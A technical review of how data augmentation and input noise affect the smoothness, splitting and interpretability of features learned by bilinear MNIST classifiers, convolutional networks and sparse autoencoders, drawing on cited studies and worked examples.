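Averaging over small shifts preserves the broad outline of a digit but removes much of the detail. Averaging over shifts of up to 7 pixels removes nearly everything except the broadest wave. The damping is uneven because some waves cancel almost completely. The finest wave, which alternates at every pixel, keeps a fifth of its strength under shifts of up to 2 pixels because four of the five positions cancel in pairs.

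If the shifts covered every position, with ink that left one side returning on the other, only a constant template would remain. It would measure only the total amount of ink, which distinguishes digits poorly. A network with a single linear template per digit therefore can't classify digits well under large shifts. A bilinear network can instead keep several copies of a template at different positions, as the next section explains.

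### Rotation

Rotating an image moves each point by its distance from the centre times the angle in radians. Rotations of up to 20 degrees (0.35 radians) either way therefore move a pixel at radius 13 by up to 4.5 pixels, but a pixel at radius 3 by only about 1. Averaging over these rotations smears a template heavily near the border and lightly in the middle.

The smearing also follows arcs around the centre. A stroke that points towards the centre becomes wider, while a stroke along an arc mostly becomes longer. A ring around the centre doesn't change, however thin it is. Rotation can therefore leave a template with soft edges where they point towards the centre and sharp edges where they follow an arc.

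### Blur

Blur multiplies the strength of each wave in an image by a factor b, which is close to 1 for broad waves and close to 0 for fine ones. The gradient for the matching part of the template shrinks by the same factor. Changing that part of the template also has only b times its usual effect on the output, so plain gradient descent corrects it at b² times the usual speed. For the finest wave and a blur of 1 pixel, b is about 0.014, which makes learning about 5,000 times slower.

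The fine part of the template may therefore keep its random initial values. These weights barely affect the response to blurred images, but they remain visible in a picture of the template and can affect the response to a sharp image. Blur makes the response smooth without necessarily smoothing the weights. With unlimited training on blurred images alone, the fine part of a linear model's template would grow, because it would have to amplify the detail that blur weakened.

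Something else has to remove the leftover weights, and weight decay can do so slowly. This fits the earlier finding by Pearce and colleagues that weight decay reduced the fine graininess of features.

Noise can also remove these weights if it is added after the blur. The blur would smooth any noise added before it, and the earlier comparison with Perlin noise suggests that smooth noise barely penalises fine patterns.

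### Results in the bilinear MNIST classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear classifiers with increasing amounts of each augmentation and displayed the leading eigenvectors. They shifted the digits by up to about 7 pixels in each direction, which they describe as roughly the farthest a digit can move without losing important information. They rotated the digits by up to 40 degrees and blurred them with a standard deviation of up to 1 pixel. They also combined each augmentation with different amounts of input noise.

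Translation stretched the features in all directions and made them smoother, as expected from the averaging argument. At the largest shifts, the eigenvectors still showed recognisable strokes, each in its own position, whereas a single averaged template would have shown a broad smudge.

Pearce and colleagues studied rotation using the digit 5, because rotating a 0 hardly changes it. A 0 is close to the ring in the example above, which averaging over rotations does not change. The features of the 5 became broader as the range of rotation increased.

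Blur had the weakest effect, making the features only somewhat smoother. The table suggests that this is partly because a 1-pixel blur preserves more than half the strength of waves that repeat up to five times across the image, and these can describe most of a digit's shape. The weights for the waves that the blur nearly removes receive very little gradient and may not change much.

Combining blur with rotation gave smooth, curved features. This also fits the argument, since rotation draws weights out along arcs and blur can soften the edges across them. All these observations come from pictures. Pearce and colleagues did not report total variation or any other measure of smoothness for these networks, so the size of each effect is unclear.

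### Why overfitting patterns become smoother patches

None of the three augmentations prevented overfitting in the networks trained without noise. Translation turned the overfitting patterns into smoother patches. With rotation, patches remained near the edges. With blur, the networks still overfitted certain edge pixels, but in a blurred form.

For a linear model with squared error, one can see why. Averaging the error over the transformations of one image gives

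average error = (w̄ · x − y)² + variance of w · (Tx)

The second term penalises a template if its response changes as the image moves. It does not penalise a response that is consistently wrong for new images, or weights on pixels that stay dark under every shift.

In the earlier example, a weight of 3 on a single pixel corrects the output for one training image with a speck of ink near a corner. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, the speck can land on any of 7 × 7 = 49 pixels. A weight of 3 on all 49 corrects the output for every shift, so the response doesn't vary and the second term is zero. Few other digits reach this part of the image even after shifting, so the patch of weights adds almost nothing to the loss on other images.

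The patch is as high as the original artefact. The averaging rule would make it only 1/49 as high, but that rule assumes that pixels near the border are lit as often as those in the middle. Here almost nothing but the speck constrains the weights on pixels near the border, so the network can fit each new position of the speck separately.

Blur has a similar effect. A blur of 1 pixel turns the speck into a soft spot with a peak brightness of 0.16. The smallest weights that correct the output have the same shape as this spot and peak at 6. The blur therefore smooths the artefact but doubles its largest weight.

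Input noise changes the balance because it penalises every weight in the patch on every image. The table shows the penalty σ²|w|² for σ² = 0.01, with noise added after the other augmentations.

| Training images | Weights that correct the output | Noise penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3 on one pixel | 0.09 |
| Shifted by up to 3 pixels | 3 on each of 49 pixels | 4.41 |
| Blurred by 1 pixel | Smooth spot with a peak of 6 | 1.13 |

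In each case, correcting this one image lowers the average error by only 0.00015. Shifts and blur therefore discourage memorisation only if noise or another penalty acts on the weights. Without such a penalty, they just change the artefact's shape.

Larger shifts should give some protection by themselves. When digits move by 7 pixels, much of their ink enters the margin, so the weights there affect many more images. The corners would stay emptier than the sides, since a digit has to move both horizontally and vertically to reach them, and few digits have ink in the corners of their bounding box. Training also covers only some of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible shifts of each image, since an image appears at most 100 times in 100 passes. Knowing where the remaining patches lay at each strength of translation would test this account, but Pearce and colleagues did not report it.

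### Exact symmetry does not make features smooth

Smoothing depends on small movements. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) describes an experiment with large ones. It uses 1,000 MNIST digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, each in four orientations 90 degrees apart, which gives 4,000 training images. The experiment leaves out the digit 9 because it looks like a rotated 6. The network has two linear layers with 5 hidden units between them.

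Gradient descent converged to an invariant solution, whose output does not change when the image is turned by 90 degrees. This supports the averaging argument, because each output's template must then equal the average of its four rotated copies. But such a template can be as jagged as before, because a speck in one corner becomes four equally sharp specks, one in each corner. Rotations through small angles join the specks into arcs.

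A penalty can also enforce a symmetry directly. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) considers equivariant layers, whose outputs change to match changes in the input; for example, shifting an image shifts the pattern of activations. The method splits each layer's weights into an equivariant part and a remainder, then adds (γ/2) times the squared size of the remainder to the training error. The paper proves that if γ is large enough, training with augmentation converges to equivariant weights exponentially fast, however far from them it starts.

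This penalty is more selective than weight decay, which shrinks both the symmetric and asymmetric parts. But it would not remove every overfitting pattern. The four specks form a perfectly symmetric pattern, so the penalty would not shrink them. Cleaning up the border requires a penalty that depends on how much evidence supports each weight, such as the one input noise provides.

### Fourier masks in a deeper network

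In a deep convolutional network, augmentation does not necessarily smooth the filters, because later layers can learn to handle the altered images. Karantzas and colleagues tested this with VGG11, a network with 11 layers of weights. They used greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes, 4,710 for training and 1,934 for validation. They trained one network without augmentation and the others with random scaling, random shifts, random rotations or adversarial changes.

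To find which spatial frequencies each network needed, they froze its weights and placed a mask in front of it that multiplies each frequency in the input image by a number. They then trained the mask to make these numbers as small as possible while keeping the network's loss the same. The network does not need any frequency whose number falls to zero.

| Augmentation | Change in the frequencies the network needed |
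|---|---|
| Change of scale | Towards low frequencies |
| Translation | Mixed, at low and middle frequencies |
| Rotation | Towards high frequencies |

Only the result for scale clearly matches the idea that augmentation smooths features. Doubling the size of an image halves the frequency of every wave in it, so a wave with 40 repeats loses 20 of them and a wave with 2 repeats loses 1. Random changes of scale therefore spread fine waves over a wide range of frequencies but shift broad ones only slightly, which makes low frequencies more reliable.

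The mixed result for translation makes sense for a convolutional network. Its filters already slide across the whole image, so it can detect a pattern in a new position without blurring the filter. It therefore has less to learn from shifted training images than a bilinear network does, because a bilinear network has separate weights for every pixel.

The result for rotation is harder to explain. Averaging a template over rotations should soften it along arcs, which would reduce some high frequencies and add none. The discrepancy might come from later layers, which could learn to combine sharp filters at many angles, or from the rotated photographs, if they had blank corners with sharp edges. Repeating the experiment with circular images would remove the corners. Karantzas and colleagues checked that the masks were stable across runs, but they trained only one network for each condition,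 so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

A mask describes which frequencies the whole network needs, so it also doesn't show what any one filter looks like. A network can need fine detail even if most of its filters are smooth.

Other evidence confirms that augmentations differ in kind as well as in strength. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, compared networks by their hidden activations for 10,000 unaltered test photographs. Their measure ignores the overall scale and rotation of the activations, so it compares only how the images' activations are arranged relative to one another. As an augmentation got stronger, this arrangement changed gradually along an orderly path, and the direction of the path differed between augmentations.

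For noise confined to a patch, weak augmentation changed the arrangement about as much as starting from different random weights, while strong augmentation changed it more. Differences found by comparing single networks, as Karantzas and colleagues did, may therefore come partly from the random starting weights. The measure ignores rotations of the activations, so it can't show whether individual units became smoother.

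### Training on blurred photographs

Vision researchers have studied blur more closely than the other augmentations because babies see poorly at first. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network to recognise faces, first on blurred images and then on sharp ones. The network developed filters that combined information over larger areas of the image, and it recognised faces across a wider range of blur.

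Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, also found wider filters after this kind of training, but the wider filters were not more useful in the network they studied. They trained one network with 250 passes through blurred faces and then 250 through sharp ones, and another with 500 passes through sharp faces. They then trained simple classifiers on each network's hidden activations. The narrower filters from sharp training worked better for recognising unfamiliar faces and indoor scenes. A third network, trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp faces throughout, was more accurate than the blur-first network at every level of blur.

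Jang and Tong (2024) made the most extensive measurements of tuning in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*. They trained eight convolutional network designs on ImageNet in three ways. Standard training used only clear images. Weak-blur training left 69.4% of images clear and blurred most of the others by 1 pixel. Strong-blur training blurred four images in five, with standard deviations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels. The images were 224 pixels wide, and the strongest blur more than halved the strength of any wave that repeated more than six times across the image.

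Jang and Tong then showed the networks striped patterns and recorded which stripe width made each unit respond most strongly. This width was narrowest in the standard networks, wider in the weak-blur networks and widest in the strong-blur networks. In most network designs, blur training also made units respond to a wider range of spatial frequencies, especially in the middle layers. All the networks were trained with the same small rotations and mirror images, so these can't account for the differences.

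Coarse and fine patterns often carry the same information, which explains this result better than the damping of gradients does. Damping can't fully explain it because a fifth or more of the training images were sharp, so the fine weights still received a useful gradient. Suppose a coarse pattern and a fine one both appear with strength 1 in every image of a class and are absent from all other images. On sharp images, any two weights that add up to 1 give the right output, and gradient descent from zero settles on ½ for each. Blur removes the fine pattern, so blurred images require a weight of 1 on the coarse one. Only a weight of 1 on the coarse pattern and 0 on the fine one fits both kinds of image.

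However, the network has to keep the fine pattern if it carries information that the coarse one lacks. Blur should therefore shift the filters less when the task depends on detail. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found one sign that filters depend on the task in this way. Their network's first-layer filters had higher frequencies when it learned 1,000 classes of object than when it learned 16. They attribute this to the need for finer distinctions.

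A smooth filter alone does not show that a network was trained with augmentation. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) compares the filters of VGG11 before and after training. The filters moved towards low frequencies in layers 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10, and in every layer except the first on ImageNet. A study of augmentation therefore needs to include an otherwise identical network trained without it, as Jang and Tong's did.

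### When the effect of early blur lasts

Results differ on whether a period of blur has a lasting effect. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of AlexNet on blurred grey photographs for 100 passes, then on sharp colour ones for another 100. After training, its first-layer filters were still tuned to lower frequencies and less colour than those of a network trained on sharp colour images throughout. The result held in five training runs and in several other set-ups, including one with filters of the usual size. Since blur and lack of colour always ended together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

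In a related experiment, Vogelsang (2025) blurred video in time by smoothing the changes between frames. This produced first-layer filters that responded to slower motion, and the filters also persisted after training continued on clear video.

Jang and Tong describe earlier work in which networks trained on gradually sharper photographs of objects soon lost their ability to recognise blurred ones. Yoshihara and colleagues also found that training on blurred images first barely improved recognition of blurred objects. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* reports Avberšek and colleagues' finding that the benefits of such training lasted only if some blurred images remained in the training set.

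The example with coarse and fine patterns suggests how both outcomes can occur. After blurred training, the weight is 1 on the coarse pattern and 0 on the fine one. If the coarse pattern is sufficient, these weights leave no error on sharp images, so further training doesn't change them. Otherwise, training on sharp images reduces the remaining error by adding weight to the fine pattern. Faces may belong to the first case and a large set of objects to the second. This would fit a comparison that Yoshihara and colleagues cite, in which early blur had a lasting benefit for faces but not for objects.

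The studies also measured different things. The 2025 AlexNet experiment found a lasting effect on first-layer filters, while most of the negative results were for recognition of blurred images. A network could keep many coarse filters in its first layer while its later layers still depend on the few fine ones. Measuring both filter frequency and recognition of blurred images in the same network, at regular intervals after the blur ends, would show whether the filters stay coarse even if recognition gets worse.

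### How later layers handle blur and movement

Yoshihara and colleagues examined where in a network tolerance to blur arises. They trained AlexNet on 16 object classes, blurring half the images in each batch with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The first-layer filters shifted slightly towards lower frequencies. First-layer activations for sharp and blurred versions of the same image had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.76 in a network trained only on sharp images. With 1,000 classes, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.65.

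In the following layers, the correlation fell steadily in the network trained on sharp images, as it extracted details that blur removes, but stayed high in the network with mixed training. Yoshihara and colleagues then replaced the first layer with fixed filters. Mixed training still made the network tolerant of blur, and its representations of the two versions of an image became more similar after the fixed layer. Smoother first-layer filters therefore help but aren't necessary for blur tolerance.

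An older experiment found the change in even later layers. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) took VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG11, and continued its training on a mix of sharp and blurred images. Sharp and blurred versions of an example image then produced similar activations at the fifth (final) pooling stage, and to a lesser extent at the fourth, but not in the early layers. The network had already learned its early filters from sharp images, so further training may have done little to change them.

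Deep networks can also respond to shifts and rotations without averaging them away. *SEIS* (2026) introduces separate scores for equivariance and invariance and applies them to networks trained with and without affine augmentation, which includes shifts and rotations. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, augmentation preserved more equivariance in the deeper layers. In a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.44 to 0.63 in an early layer of the decoder, which reconstructs the image's layout, while invariance stayed fairly low.

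A smeared template responds in much the same way wherever a pattern appears, so its output carries little information about the pattern's position. The layers in these networks kept some of that information because their activations changed predictably as the image moved. A deep network can do this by combining many sharp features, whereas the averaging argument allows only one template for each output.

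## Why shifted training images split one feature into several

Large shifts of the training images smooth a bilinear MNIST classifier's features and also split some of them into several. When Pearce and colleagues shifted images by up to 7 pixels in each direction, they found that several important eigenvectors detected the same pattern in different places, and that the effective rank rose. They show pictures of these split features but don't report how much the rank rose, and they offer no explanation. The algebra of bilinear layers suggests a possible explanation, but their experiments don't test it.

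### One template or several detectors

A single template that has to work at every position tends towards the average of its shifted copies, which has less contrast than the original. In the earlier example, a bar 3 pixels wide moved up to 7 pixels either way. A template that matches the bar exactly gives a response of 3, while the averaged template gives 0.6. The averaged template also gives 0.6 for any three lit pixels near the middle of the row, whether or not they form a bar.

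A bilinear layer can instead have a detector for each position and add up their squared responses. If v is the template and Tₛ shifts the image by s pixels, the sum is

score = Σ (v · Tₛx)² = xᵀ(Σ vₛvₛᵀ)x, where vₛ = Tₛᵀv

Each vₛ is a copy of the template, shifted in the opposite direction. Each term vₛvₛᵀ has rank 1, so the rank of the whole matrix is at most the number of shifts. The rank equals that number if no copy is a weighted sum of the others. The averaged template has rank 1 however many shifts there are.

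### A ring of four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels in a ring, so a pattern shifted off one end reappears at the other. Let v = (1, 1, 0, 0) be a stroke on two neighbouring pixels. Its four shifted copies are (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and their average is (½, ½, ½, ½).

| Image | Averaged template, squared | Sum over four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0), a stroke | 1 | 6 |
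| (0, 1, 1, 0), the stroke shifted | 1 | 6 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), two separate pixels | 1 | 4 |

The averaged template can't distinguish a stroke from two separate pixels. The four detectors can, and their total is the same wherever the stroke is. Their matrix has 2 on the diagonal, 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 for each pair of opposite pixels. Diagonalising it gives these features:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
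|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 4 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 0 |

The rank is 3 rather than 4 because the first and third copies add up to the same vector as the second and fourth.

The eigenvectors are waves that repeat zero, one or two times around the ring, not strokes. They are waves on a ring of any size, because summing over all positions makes each entry of the matrix depend only on the distance between two pixels, and sine waves diagonalise every such matrix. The choice of pattern affects only the eigenvalues, which depend on how strongly the pattern contains each wave.

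The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2 are the same wave, shifted by one pixel. The layer needs both to detect a wave at any position, because the response to either one alone depends on the wave's position. For a sine and a cosine, the two squared responses add up to a constant, since sin² + cos² = 1.

This may also explain why a split can appear without large shifts, as in the two leading eigenvectors for the top stroke of the digit 5. People write that stroke at slightly different heights, so the original images already contain small shifts. Pearce and colleagues compare the two eigenvectors to Gabor filters, whose stripes form short waves.

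### Limited shifts

MNIST digits move within a frame rather than around a ring, so their eigenvectors can be more local than sine waves. On three pixels, the detectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) gave eigenvectors proportional to (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1) when both positions were equally important. If the left position counts three times as much, the eigenvectors are roughly proportional to (1, 1.2, 0.2) and (−0.6, 0.4, 1). The first now resembles the left stroke. The second puts most of its weight on the far end of the right stroke, with a negative weight on the left that keeps it at right angles to the first.

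Eigenvectors of the same digit are at right angles to each other, so they can't be exact copies of a pattern at overlapping positions unless positive and negative weights happen to cancel. Copies that don't overlap are at right angles, so eigenvectors can reproduce them exactly.

Overlap also limits how many features matter. For the 3-pixel bar in 15 positions, the matrix has rank 15, but its eigenvalues have an effective count of only 7.4. A stroke 3 pixels high and 10 pixels wide, shifted by up to 7 pixels horizontally and vertically, has 225 positions and an effective count of about 20. A trained network could work with fewer features, since it only has to separate ten digits and doesn't need to respond equally at every position.

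### Spare capacity

On a ring where all shifts are equally likely, splitting provably never makes the fit worse. Shifting all of a classifier's matrices by the same amount leaves its average loss unchanged, because the data look the same after a shift. The scores depend linearly on the matrices, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so averaging the matrices over all shifts gives a classifier whose average loss is no higher than the original's.

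However, the averaged matrices usually have a higher rank, and a narrow layer may have too few hidden units to represent them. Weight decay also discourages splitting because it reduces rank. A network with fewer hidden units or stronger decay should therefore learn fewer, broader copies. Pearce and colleagues found that narrower networks had a lower rank, but they don't report varying the width and the shifts together.

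### Local filters from shift-symmetric data

Hidden units in ordinary networks can also learn shifted copies of the same feature. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained fully connected networks, in which every hidden unit has a separate weight for each pixel. The networks learned to distinguish artificial images with broad patches from ones with finer patches. The images were 28 by 28 pixels and had the same statistics at every position.

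A network with 100 hidden units reached more than 98% accuracy. About half its units had large weights only in one small region, while the rest had wave-like weight patterns across the whole image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the local units together covered the entire input, and their weights closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data.

The local filters depended on the sharp edges in the images. Ingrosso and Goldt repeated the experiment with Gaussian images that looked blurred but had the same average product for every pair of pixels as the originals. The network was only slightly less accurate, but all its units learned wave-shaped filters.

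This contrast doesn't carry over directly to eigenvectors. On the four-pixel ring, four local detectors and three waves compute the same quadratic score, and diagonalising the matrix always gives the waves. In a ReLU network, replacing local units with waves generally changes the function, so the finer structure of the data can favour either kind of unit. The hidden units of a bilinear network could be local even when its eigenvectors are not.

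Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, explained how a single ReLU unit becomes local. Early in training, each weight's growth depends on the correlation between its pixel and the unit's total input. A function they call the amplifier converts this correlation into growth, and a second term limits the overall size of the weights. If the amplifier rises more than proportionally with the correlation, pixels with slightly higher correlations gain weight fastest, which raises their correlations further, and the weights form a local bump. If it rises less than proportionally, the weights spread out into a wave.

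The shape of the amplifier depends on the distribution of pixel values, and especially on its excess kurtosis:

excess kurtosis = (average of x⁴)/(average of x²)² − 3

where x is the pixel's value minus its mean. It is −2 for a pixel that is equally often −1 and 1, zero for a Gaussian pixel, and positive for a pixel with rare, extreme values. Sufficiently negative values produced local weights, and sufficiently positive ones did not. Lufkin and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a large family of distributions with elliptical contours always leads to waves, even if the unit's total input has a very high kurtosis.

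Their equation also predicts where a bump forms. When started from the same random weights as the trained unit, it gave the exact position in 26 of 28 runs. All positions are equivalent in the data, so the starting weights determine where the bump forms. This could explain why units with different starting weights end up covering different parts of the image, although the equation describes only one unit.

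Networks with ten units mostly followed the same rule, but when the output weights could also change, some units remained wave-like even with negative excess kurtosis.

It is unclear whether this theory applies to MNIST. A pixel's excess kurtosis is −2 if it is fully lit in half the images, −0.67 if it is lit in a quarter of them, and 5.1 if it is lit in a tenth. The theory also assumes that the data's statistics are the same at every position and don't change when light and dark are swapped, and MNIST meets neither condition.

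### Families of rotated and reflected features

Convolutional networks don't need shifted copies of a filter, but they can still learn copies that differ in other ways. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many such families in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. One family has ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. Others detect the same colour contrast in different hues, or dog heads that face left and right. Circle detectors for different sizes mostly appear in different layers.

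Rotating an image that activates one curve detector activates the other copies in turn. A later curve detector has positive weights from earlier detectors of the same orientation and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation, and the spatial layout of these weights also rotates with the detector's orientation.

Photographs already contain curves at every angle, so these families can form without augmentation, though augmentation can make them more likely to form. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) reports that augmentation makes the activations of image networks change more predictably when the input is transformed. Reducing a network's capacity has the same effect, so such predictable responses don't always depend on spare units.

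### Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

"Feature splitting" has a different meaning in research on language models. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations to learn a set of features, called a dictionary. When they train a larger dictionary on the same model, one feature often divides into several narrower ones. This changes the description of the language model but not the model itself, whereas training on shifted images changed the MNIST classifiers themselves.

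Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a language model with one layer and 512 MLP units. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three. One responded more strongly to letters, another responded more strongly to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 features, there were many more base64 features.

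The distinction between letters and digits was useful to the model. The model receives text in chunks, and adjacent digits normally form one chunk, so another digit is unlikely to follow a single-digit chunk. The digit feature made the model less likely to predict a digit next in such cases.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model has a large set of specific "true" features, and that a small dictionary summarises groups of them. Features can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so the groups do not form a simple tree.

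Some splits may instead result from the sparsity penalty. Suppose two features at right angles are often active together, each with strength 1. If the penalty is the sum of activations, using both features gives a penalty of 2, while using a single feature that points in the combined direction gives √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder can therefore reduce the penalty by adding a feature for the combination, even if the model has no separate feature for it.

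### Continuous families

Recent research treats many related features as samples from a continuous family, such as the days of the year or the shades of a colour. In a model's activations, such a family forms a curved manifold. Images of a stroke at every position also form a curved manifold, so the same idea can help explain both kinds of splitting.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a few directions that are all used across the whole manifold, or tile it with many features that each respond to one part. On the four-pixel ring, the three waves capture the family of strokes, while the four stroke detectors tile it. Eigenvectors tend to capture a manifold because they must be at right angles to each other, whereas a sparsity penalty encourages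 tiling because the penalty is lower when few features are active at once.

In the simple example of a circle, two axes can describe any point, but features with non-negative activations need four directions, one for each end of each axis. With four evenly spaced features, reconstructing a point exactly requires a total activation of 1.27 on average. This falls to 1.05 with 8 features and 1.01 with 24, because a feature nearly always lies close to the right direction. Adding features keeps lowering the penalty, but by less each time.

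In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this in trained autoencoders, which used dozens of features to cover a circle before the loss levelled off. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped adding features early. Michaud and colleagues warn that common manifolds could use up features needed for rarer patterns. In one simulation with a single manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features captured only 3 million distinct patterns, but they could not establish whether this happens in real models.

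Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of capture and tiling in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Autoencoders used many more features for each manifold than its dimensions required, and the features overlapped. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders learned some features that responded to the decade and others that responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year.

### Reading a split feature

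Splitting gives a reader more features to examine and makes each one less informative. It can also make a pattern look less important than it is, because its strength is spread across several eigenvalues. Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpreting features from a tiled manifold in isolation can be misleading. Changing just one of these features can also move the activations off the manifold, which may explain why controlling models through single features often works poorly.

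Keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues is riskier when features split. On the four-pixel ring, an image with one lit pixel scores 2 at every position. Dropping (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 but keeping its partner leaves the score at 2 at two positions and lowers it to 1 at the other two. Eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues should therefore be kept or dropped together.

Such a pair is also not unique. In the ring example, the vectors (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 would work equally well. Two training runs could therefore produce different pictures of the same function, so a fair comparison has to consider each pair as a whole.

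Grouping the copies can remove much of the extra work. Olah and colleagues compare a family of features to code that appears in many places but that a programmer has to understand only once. They warn, however, that finding the families takes effort and that one member may have an exception the others lack.

Before conversion to pixels, different eigenvectors of the same digit always have a cosine similarity of zero, even if they detect the same stroke in different places, so this measure can't identify shifted copies. A better test is to shift one feature's picture across the other and record the best match. Ingrosso and Goldt used a distance that ignores position, and it separated their hidden units into local and wave-like groups.

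In language models, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered known families, such as colours and temperatures, and revealed a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the features' directions did not reliably find these families. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping features after training a workaround, because features that belong to several families blur the results.

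An autoencoder can also learn the groups during training. In the bilinear autoencoders that Dooms and colleagues described in 2026, a feature needs only two directions to capture a circle and three to capture a sphere. But the feature's single activation may not show the position on the circle, just as sin² + cos² is the same at every angle. Finding the position then requires looking at the separate directions.

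Designing an autoencoder to group its features doesn't fully prevent splitting. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests autoencoders whose features come in blocks, each meant to represent a whole manifold. Some manifolds were split, almost always between two blocks. Both blocks began to specialise in the same manifold at about the same time, then diverged until they represented nearly perpendicular parts of it. Splits were less common than in ordinary sparse autoencoders, but they occurred with 128, 256 and 512 blocks.

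## Whether cleaner features are more interpretable, accurate or robust

Pearce and colleagues judged by eye that input noise made the features of their MNIST classifiers easier to understand. But people can misinterpret features that look clean, and a network with such features can still make mistakes. Tests with people, accuracy comparisons and adversarial attacks show how reliable this visual impression is.

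### Tests on people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand individual units in nine image networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images activated it more strongly, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. After quality checks, the study had 76,000 responses covering 767 units.

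With natural photographs as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time. Newer and more accurate models scored no better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old by then. Participants' understanding was also shallow. The two new images initially came from the extremes of the unit's range, and scores fell sharply when the researchers chose slightly less extreme images for two of the networks.

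Zimmermann and colleagues found at most a weak, non-significant relation between how rarely a unit fired and the human scores for how easy it was to understand. A stronger relation was plausible, because a unit that rarely fires should respond to something specific. They measured rarity as the average share of image positions where the unit was off, and as the share of images that left it off everywhere. They also tested whether units with sharply localised activity were easier to understand, using the local contrast of the activation map. In the convolutional networks, the correlation between this contrast and the scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. With 84 units per model, a correlation has to exceed about 0.2 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the tests could have missed a weak relation but probably not a strong one.

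The study includes two versions of the classifier ResNet-50 that differ only in that one was adversarially trained, which tends to make filters smoother. Participants did significantly better with the adversarially trained version when the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. But natural photographs were still far more helpful, and with photographs most differences between the nine models were not significant. Adversarial training therefore made the synthetic images more useful, but the study provides little evidence that it made the units themselves easier to understand.

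### A flaw in the test, and a newer one

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants could partly solve the 2023 task by elimination. The team replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The original study had ranked ResNet-50 higher, at 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 ranks higher when those scores are measured from the new baselines.

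Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong answers. Participants saw images that activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responded. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

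This time a form of sparsity did predict the results. The researchers measured how local a feature's response was with the Hoyer index, which is closely related to the effective count. If a heatmap has n pixels and an effective count of c, then

locality = (√n − √c)/(√n − 1)

Locality is 1 if the feature responds at a single pixel and 0 if it responds equally everywhere. For a heatmap of 784 pixels, an effective count of 49 pixels gives a locality of 0.78, and a count of 400 gives 0.30. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking scores and 0.99 with how well the descriptions matched the images. Accuracy on ImageNet had no significant correlation with either.

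The correlation comes from only six models, which differ in training data and objective as well as locality. It also uses averages for whole models, so it doesn't show that the more local features within a model are easier to understand. This may explain part of the difference from the 2023 study, which compared units within each model. The newer study also used sparse-autoencoder features, which should mix fewer patterns than ordinary units.

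The result gives some support to the idea that removing stray weights helps people interpret features. A template with weights scattered around the border responds to ink far from its main stroke, so removing them should make its response more local. However, a heatmap shows where a network responds in an image, while the effective pixel count describes an MNIST eigenvector's weights. A direct test would be to train bilinear classifiers with different amounts of noise and ask people to predict which new digits activate each eigenvector.

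Tests of interpretability should not rely on how confident people feel. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but it had the lowest clicking score of the six models, 71 where chance is 50. The best model, a supervised transformer of similar size, scored 86, though participants were slightly less confident about its features. Researchers who judge features by eye could also feel confident about features they don't understand well.

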